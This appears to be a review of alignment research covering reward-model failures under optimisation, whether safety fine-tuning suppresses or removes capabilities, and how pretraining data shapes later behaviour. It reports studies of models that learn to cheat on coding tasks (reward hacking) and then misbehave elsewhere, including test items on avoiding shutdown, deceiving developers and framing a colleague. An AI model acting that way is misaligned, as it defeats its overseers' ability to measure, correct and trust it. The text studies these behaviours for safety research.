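A reward model that works well for best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, can still fail in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models in both uses, with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward. Three performed similarly in selection, but when the researchers trained policies against them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, two of the three soon led to worse responses. Training can keep moving the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas selection can only choose among responses the starting policy already writes.

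Benchmark scores can be just as misleading. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models scored similarly on standard tests of preference accuracy. Reward rose steadily during training with either model, but only one of the resulting policies kept improving on independent tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed.

Despite such cases, audit scores can still predict outcomes moderately well, though the theorem rules out certainty. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of error, then optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

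A reward can also remain accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated this reward, then trained Qwen3-1.7B against it and compared the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The reward's calibration error on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler reward built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and responses grew longer but did not receive more reward for their length. These questions had answers that a key could check, which makes calibration much easier than for open-ended writing.

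### What published corrections have established

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models or in preference training. For five of the methods, they found evidence that the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five this evidence comes from their own best-of-N test. Twelve other papers evaluated the resulting policies and found an improvement, but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. No paper provided all the evidence the second theorem requires, and none measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses.

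This lack of evidence does not show that most corrections fail, and some of the twelve improvements are substantial. Shen and colleagues (2023), for example, trained a small additional model to absorb the effect of length and discarded it before training the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an ordinary reward model about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its responses were shorter.

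Other results have been harder to reproduce. In the original experiments, ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, produced better policies than an ordinary reward model at the same response length. Two groups later rebuilt it and found no advantage. But one compared responses of different lengths, and the policy the other trained with ODIN did worse than it had before training, so that run may have failed.

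Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should test it with best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two policies of different origins. The test should measure whichever of length, confidence and sycophancy the correction targets, and report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds that developers should keep checking during training, for example by looking for responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. Quality has to be measured by something other than the reward being optimised, because a judge with the same preferences would also overrate a policy that had learned to exploit them.

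## Whether safety fine-tuning removes a behaviour or suppresses it

Training against a reward changes which responses a language model tends to write, but not necessarily which ones it can write. A model that no longer gives dangerous advice may have lost the ability, or it may have kept the ability and learned not to use it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters when someone later trains the model on new data or uses it in a setting that the safety training did not cover.

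### How to tell the difference

Fine-tuning removes a capability if it leaves the model in the same position as one that never had it. It suppresses the capability if the model no longer shows it but keeps most of what is needed to produce it. To tell which has happened, researchers train a probe on the model's activations to see whether the relevant information is still there, and they train the model further to see how quickly the behaviour comes back.

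Both tests need a comparison with a model that never had the capability. Any model that understands stories will encode something about their plots, so a probe that detects plot twists doesn't show that the model can still write them. Barez and colleagues, looking back at the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. Enough training will teach almost any behaviour to almost any model, so a behaviour's quick return during further training is evidence of suppression only if a model that never had it takes clearly longer to learn it.

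### Why a gate satisfies the training objective

Suppose a model can give harmful advice on 100 topics and uses separate weights for each. Its tendency to answer on topic k has strength cₖ = 4, and its tendency to refuse has strength r, a single number shared by all the topics. The model refuses with probability σ(r − cₖ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start r = 0, so it refuses 1.8% of the time.

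The model refuses 98.2% of the time whether training raises r to 8 and leaves every cₖ unchanged, or removes the advice by setting every cₖ to 0 and raises r to 4. The loss, −log σ(r − cₖ), is 0.018 in both cases, so the objective does not favour either solution.

Gradient descent, however, mostly changes r. Every training example pushes r upwards, but only one in a hundred affects any particular cₖ, so r moves 100 times as fast. By the time the model refuses 98.2% of the time, r has risen to 7.92 and each cₖ has fallen only from 4 to 3.92. The gradient is proportional to the probability of not refusing, which has shrunk from 0.98 to 0.018, so more training of the same kind will barely change the cₖ. The model has therefore learned a gate, and if later training lowers r, the advice on all 100 topics comes back at once.

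Real networks are not this simple, but *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration of the gradient within a single response. After pretraining, a language model already tends to continue a refusal it has begun. The later tokens of a refusal are therefore probable before safety training, so they contribute little gradient, and most of the learning goes into the first few tokens. The model learns to begin a refusal but learns little about what to do once a harmful answer is under way.

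### The wrapper experiments

Much of the early evidence for suppression came from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They studied small networks whose capabilities they knew exactly. They compiled some of these networks from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, a network learned during pretraining to count the letter a in a string. In one version, b was the letter to count in only 0.1% of the counting examples. Fine-tuning then trained the network to count b, often on strings with exactly one more b than a, where it could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

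With a low learning rate, the network seems to have left its ability to count a's almost unchanged and added a small part that transforms the output of that ability. Jain and colleagues call this part a wrapper. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers, and deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's.

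They then trained the network to count a again. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if b had been rare. A control network that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and learned it only at the higher of two learning rates. The surviving capability therefore saved about a third of the training when b was rare, which is less than the word "wrapper" suggests. The higher learning rate also changed the network more, and when b was rare it reduced what the probes could find.

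Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop including plot twists. One corrected model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the corrected model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 steps the control had caught up. This is consistent with suppression, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, and four of the six corrected models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining.

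### What changes inside a language model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) later studied how safety fine-tuning makes a model treat safe and unsafe requests differently. They built artificial instructions out of a task and an object, because neither alone makes a request unsafe. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless. They compared three fine-tuning methods on small networks and checked their main findings on the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

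Let W be a layer's weights before safety fine-tuning and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes. An input a to the layer then produces

Wa + ΔWa.

The added term ΔWa was close to zero for safe requests but much larger for unsafe ones, where it was nearly at right angles to anything W could produce. The activations of safe and unsafe requests therefore formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. A single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones.

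So safety fine-tuning changed the representation of unsafe requests considerably. But a vector at right angles to Wa cannot cancel it, so the original result is still part of the sum, although the non-linear step that follows may alter it. The mechanism is also weak when the model represents an unsafe request much as it represents a safe one, because ΔW then has little effect on the request. Developers can strengthen the mechanism, however. When Jain and colleagues moved the weights further in the same direction, to W + αΔW with α above 1, the weakest of the three methods became substantially more robust and the model still handled safe requests well.

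A small change to the weights can affect many neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO can make a model's text less toxic, which Andrew Lee and colleagues had attributed earlier that year to weaker activity in a few toxic neurons.

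Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by the neuron's activity on the current input. Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to the direction of a toxicity probe, and set each one's activity in the original model to its average after DPO. Across four models, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. The vectors vᵢ hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between before and after. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in a way that lowered toxicity, while the others raised it and cancelled part of the effect. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that lowered toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative. Copying the shifts of all four groups into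 the original model lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is not very surprising, since the four groups together contain every neuron whose shift lowered toxicity.

In another experiment, they edited the activity of neurons while the model ran, without changing any weights. With suitable settings, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it also reduced language quality. The edited models still had all the weights they had used to write toxic text, so a large fall in toxicity is not evidence that the capability has gone.

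### Misalignment that survived chat-style training

A model that learns to suppress a behaviour in chat conversations may not suppress it on other kinds of input. The best-known case comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating (reward hacking). Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

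MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave these models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions.

One mitigation, inoculation prompting, worked much better. The training prompts tell the model that cheating is allowed, so that learning to cheat does not lead it to misbehave more generally. This reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. The method prevents the error instead of correcting it afterwards. However, when MacDiarmid and colleagues added such prompts to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tests.

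In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also attributes misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models largely to missing safety training data, rather than to some part of the training having rewarded the behaviour. The vast majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use, and in agentic tests the models reverted to tendencies from pretraining. This fits the argument about gradients, because without agentic examples, good behaviour on agentic tasks depends entirely on whether what the models learned from chat carries over.

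Adding some agentic examples may not be enough either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The proposed reason is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways.

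It is less clear how reliably reward hacking causes misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the training with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat consistently, but their misalignment varied widely. Among the runs with listed results, the average misalignment rate ranged from about 2% to 15%, and much of it often came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The researchers did no safety training after the reinforcement learning, so their results are not evidence for or against the 70% figure.

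Dubiński and colleagues tested whether later training removes a different kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code makes it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned this model again on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. The rate was about ten times higher when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, which resembled the insecure-code training data.

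However, this higher rate was only 0.41%, and it came from two of the eight questions. Much more misalignment remained when the two kinds of data were mixed in a single training run. With 20% insecure code, the rate was below 0.4% on standard questions but 22.3% with the coding prompt. Later benign training therefore removed most of the misalignment, including most of what would not have shown up on standard questions.

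Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness in their experiments. Misalignment returned under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form, sometimes even when they had the opposite meaning. This return was weaker when GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, and when the training data for another model included written reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' training had both properties, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

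### Corrections that last longer

Some corrections survive a good deal of further training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to misbehave, corrected them with several methods, and then continued training to see whether the misbehaviour returned. One model learned to choose a wrong answer to an exam question whenever the prompt hinted at it. Another learned to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers to all sorts of questions.

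They compared supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and a GRPO variant called PEARL. In PEARL, the model sometimes has to continue a stored bad response from partway through, and is rewarded for recovering. Ordinary safety training rarely gives the model this practice. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B misbehaved.

| Misbehaviour | When measured | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
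|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong hints (70.3% before correction) | Right after correction | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| | After 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers (29.5% before correction) | Right after correction | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| | After 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

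Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate of following hints for all three methods, so PEARL's advantage in that row comes from its lower starting point. Its advantage on harmful answers is more impressive, because the rate hardly rose. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 examples of following hints better than PEARL did, perhaps because its training data dealt directly with the hints.

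These figures also allow a rough relearning test. GPT-OSS-20B originally followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time, and training it to cheat with 2,000 examples raised this to 70.3%. The same number of examples raised the rate in the corrected models to only 22% to 36%. If the training settings were comparable, the models relearned to cheat more slowly than they had first learned it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a thin gate. This doesn't prove that the corrections removed the behaviour, because they had taught the models to respond to hints with the right answer, and the new training had to overcome that first.

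*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives further evidence that the effects of safety training can last. Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. The researchers had expected the helpfulness training to undo most of those gains, as earlier work had found with chat models.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's representations broadly. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task alters behaviour on many others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that link emergent misalignment to coherent changes of direction in representation space rather than scattered errors. But a change can be coherent without removing the original behaviour. In the example with 100 topics, raising r changes the model's behaviour on every topic, and it is also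 the easiest change to reverse.

### Training a fresh network on corrected outputs

If the remnants of a suppressed capability are stored in a network's weights, a network with new weights and the same outputs should not have them. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model served as the benchmark for perfect removal of Korean.

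Lee and colleagues then trained two other networks to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both came to match the outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers then trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the network that had started as the bilingual model learned it much faster. The other learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. An experiment that kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division had the same result.

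Even fine-tuning towards ideal outputs had therefore only suppressed the capability. The two networks gave nearly the same outputs, so they must differ in their weights and the internal computations those weights support, and behavioural tests alone cannot show that a capability has been removed.

Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The limited information in those outputs helps the developer here, because the new network can learn only what they contain.

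In practice, developers have no ideal model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the unwanted capability with ordinary unlearning methods, which fine-tune a model to do badly on chosen material, and then distilled the result into a fresh network. This network relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. Distillation worked less well when the initial suppression was poorer. In arithmetic, it helped less after an unlearning method that left 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones than after the best method, which left 80% and 1.3%. Distillation would presumably also pass on any misbehaviour that still shows in the suppressed model's outputs.

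Distilling into a fresh network takes a great deal of computation. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that only partly damages the suppressed model's weights θ, replacing them with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α requires a longer repair but makes the capability harder to relearn, and in the language experiment the trade-off was roughly linear. Removal was thus a matter of degree, and more of it cost more computation. At the strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

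The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. It slowed relearning, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

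## How far pretraining shows through later training

Relearning tests check a finished model for traces of earlier training. A more direct test varies the earlier training and keeps the later training fixed. If post-training erased earlier learning, models with identical post-training would end up alike, whatever text they were pretrained on. These experiments take a lot of compute because each version may need its own pretraining run, so most use fairly small models and only one run per version.

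### Text about AI in the training data

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI, much of it about AI that deceives people or escapes their control. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this writing makes the models themselves behave worse. The study used models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on another 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully selected text.

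The researchers trained one model on this text unfiltered and a second on the same text without the documents that discussed AI, which made up between 8% and 9% of the total. They trained two others on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other. All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations followed by DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

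Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions whose situations also appeared in the synthetic documents. The models in the last two rows received those documents only in one billion extra tokens of training just before post-training.

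| Text before post-training | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
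| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

With the same post-training and prompt, the model chose the misaligned action about 34% of the time without the added text about well-behaved AI and 9% of the time with it. The gap was similar (31% against 7%) on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, so the models had not simply memorised the right answers.

The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that models imitate the AI they read about. A model trained with added text about badly behaved AI throughout was worse than the unfiltered model at first, but better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This is plausible, since post-training has a distinct feature to work on if the model represents misbehaviour clearly. But adding less than a tenth as much of the same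 kind of text at the end left the model worse than the unfiltered one. The explanation also doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the model's misalignment had already dropped early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The researchers could not explain this drop.

The post-training was also fairly weakly targeted at these answers, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by an AI. OLMo-2 7B, another openly available model of similar size, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time under the same prompt, so a low rate doesn't seem to require these documents. But the two models differ in many other ways.

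### More demanding post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, trained another on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, with no safety training.

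On the multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on most tests, and both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI hypothesizes that the documents mainly made questions of alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaved. That would also fit the third row of the table. The effect of the documents' actual message had largely disappeared outside situations like those they described.

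The amount of later training may matter less than whether its examples distinguish between the rules a model could be following. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this with an invented task in which a model assigns trading runs to crews. They midtrained one model on documents about AI dispatchers who followed a charter, with rules such as favouring the crew that had received the fewest runs that year. They midtrained another on documents about dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

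When the two rules conflicted in later tests, the choice made by GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, depended on its midtraining documents, which amounted to 190 million tokens. It followed the charter 90% of the time after one set of documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the other. But replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule reduced charter-following to 13% and choosing the cheapest crew to 46%.

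The 2% of examples that aren't ambiguous probably have such a large effect because a model that follows the charter already gets the ambiguous ones right. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from that 2%, and training can reduce it only by moving the model towards price. Qiu and colleagues found a similarly sharp change for spurious features between a 99% correlation and a perfect one. If nothing in the later data distinguishes two rules, the earlier training determines which one the model follows, but a small amount of evidence can be enough to reverse this.

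The reversal did not remove what the model had learned about the charter, which it still described and endorsed in conversation about as often as before. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning on another model, that model sometimes quoted phrases in its written reasoning that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Asking a model about its principles would therefore not have revealed the change.

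Midtraining also only partly made up for rules that fine-tuning left out. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% without it. For the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two missing clauses without giving worked examples.

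Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple artificial setting, and expect leading developers to have better methods. Still, their results and OpenAI's are both evidence against relying on early documents to control behaviour that post-training never demonstrates.

### Differences that appear only under further training

Two models can also behave alike after fine-tuning and then respond differently to the next stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion weights, which had processed about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text that pairs harmful requests and unsafe drafts with critiques and revisions. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which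 taught them to refuse harmful requests.

At that point, the copies were within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO with ordinary helpfulness data, which weakened refusal in every copy. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy last trained on web pages, but by 24.0 in the copy last trained on safety text. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. The safety copy also lost less of its refusal than the web copy when both were trained by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety.

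The order of the training text also mattered. When two copies trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, only the copy that trained on the safety text last was protected. This is consistent with the benefit that Tice and colleagues found from adding text throughout training, because their additions continued until the end of midtraining. The protection almost vanished when the final 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion others. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need much more safety text to get the same effect.

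Earlier data can also affect how far a later error spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this by training small models on an artificial language, which let them control everything the models learned. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data, trained each model to give the other kind everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.

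The experiment measured how much the misaligned answers increased on the same task in other areas. On the easiest task, pretraining made little difference, and the increase stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest, it grew from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. It also grew relative to the increase in the area used for fine-tuning, from 20% to 37%, so more thorough learning of the misaligned answers in that area was not the only reason. The alignment training in between had therefore not fully cancelled the effect of pretraining, at least for tasks the model had learned less well. However, the labels were arbitrary, so the experiment cannot show whether real harmful behaviour spreads in the same way.

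### Values that reward models inherit

Because a reward model starts out as a trained language model, its scores may reflect preferences that no annotator expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on language models from either the Llama or Gemma family. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all possible one-token answers, not just those a language model happens to write.

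The rankings were summarised using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". Over 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Over 27 negative questions, such as those about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized. An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The top answer was a form of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and a form of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

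The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In the formula for a policy trained on a reward, the reward of a response is, up to a constant, proportional to

log q − log p,

where p is the response's probability before training and q its probability afterwards. Taking p from Gemma and q from Llama therefore gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw difference overstates words that neither model would ever say. A word with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama gets 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score to almost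 nothing and the second to 0.48. On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

To measure how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data from another source, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two models close together. The source of the data had little effect.

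That threshold does not hold for every model. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap remained between another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. That group had deliberately preserved the original models' ability to generate text, which may also have preserved their values. In the controlled runs, the researchers trained only small matrices added to the network's weights, so training all the weights might have closed the gap sooner.

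The difference probably lasts because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and preference data seldom includes a choice between them. An inherited value would remain even if every preference label were correct, unlike a bias towards length that comes from annotators' choices. A developer could reduce it by choosing another base model or by collecting preference pairs that address the value directly.

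### Knowledge that was never learned

Filtering pretraining data is the early intervention with the clearest lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on certain biology topics that could be misused, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. A keyword list flagged documents for possible removal, and in some versions a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

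The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the targeted knowledge. When researchers tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on relevant text, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards in the comparison but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The filtered models had to learn the material for the first time, while further training could recover knowledge that post-training had left in place.

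O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. They also acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, is not very much. Finally, they note that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool.

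Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other groups had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of those documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. The results on AI misalignment fit this distinction, since removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices much less than adding examples of good behaviour did.

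### Acting early or patching later

The main drawback of intervening during pretraining is that mistakes are expensive to reverse. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, and leading models cost far more. Developers also have to know in advance what data to filter out or add. Many errors become visible only when people use the finished model, and by then filtering can help only the next model.

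Filtering can also remove knowledge that people need, because biology that could be misused also has medical and scientific uses. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. A company that keeps its model's weights private could return some of the lost knowledge to trusted users by supplying documents in the prompt. Adding text can also weaken a model's abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points, and the model that had received text about well-behaved AI throughout lost 11 points on a test of school science. With only one run per model, some of the drop may be chance.

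Some early interventions can be made without a new pretraining run. Adding the text about well-behaved AI in a final billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total, gave 9.4% misaligned choices under the helpful-assistant prompt, almost the same as adding it throughout. The average loss of ability was smaller, at about two points. A developer can do this to an existing model and try again if the result is poor.

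Patching later takes even fewer resources and can address errors nobody expected. It can also work broadly. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give harmful responses on one kind of task, then fine-tuned them on good responses. Good examples from a single task and subject area usually brought misalignment close to zero across a wide range of prompts, even when the harmful training had used a different task. But these were chat prompts, and chat-style safety training can leave misbehaviour in agentic settings.

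The case for combining early and late measures is strongest when they cover different weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data, then added a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the unwanted material. The safeguard made the filtered models less able to use information supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone could not prevent. Filtering added the resistance to further training that the safeguard lacked. The combination still failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the information.

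How much midtraining improves behaviour depends on what post-training demonstrates. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of the model's intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Early documents can therefore help a model generalise from good examples. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps most when post-training fully specifies the desired behaviour, and that it does not make up for missing or contradictory examples.

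In *Alignment Pretraining*, pretraining followed by post-training did not clearly produce better behaviour than pretraining alone. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions about 9% of the time before post-training and between 9% and 14% of the time afterwards, depending on the prompt. The post-training had little to do with the tested behaviour and did not improve it, though the model still needed that training to become a usable assistant.

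Many developers start from a model that someone else pretrained and may not know what text was used. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a model report what it was trained on last, because tests of its current behaviour may not show how it will respond to further training.
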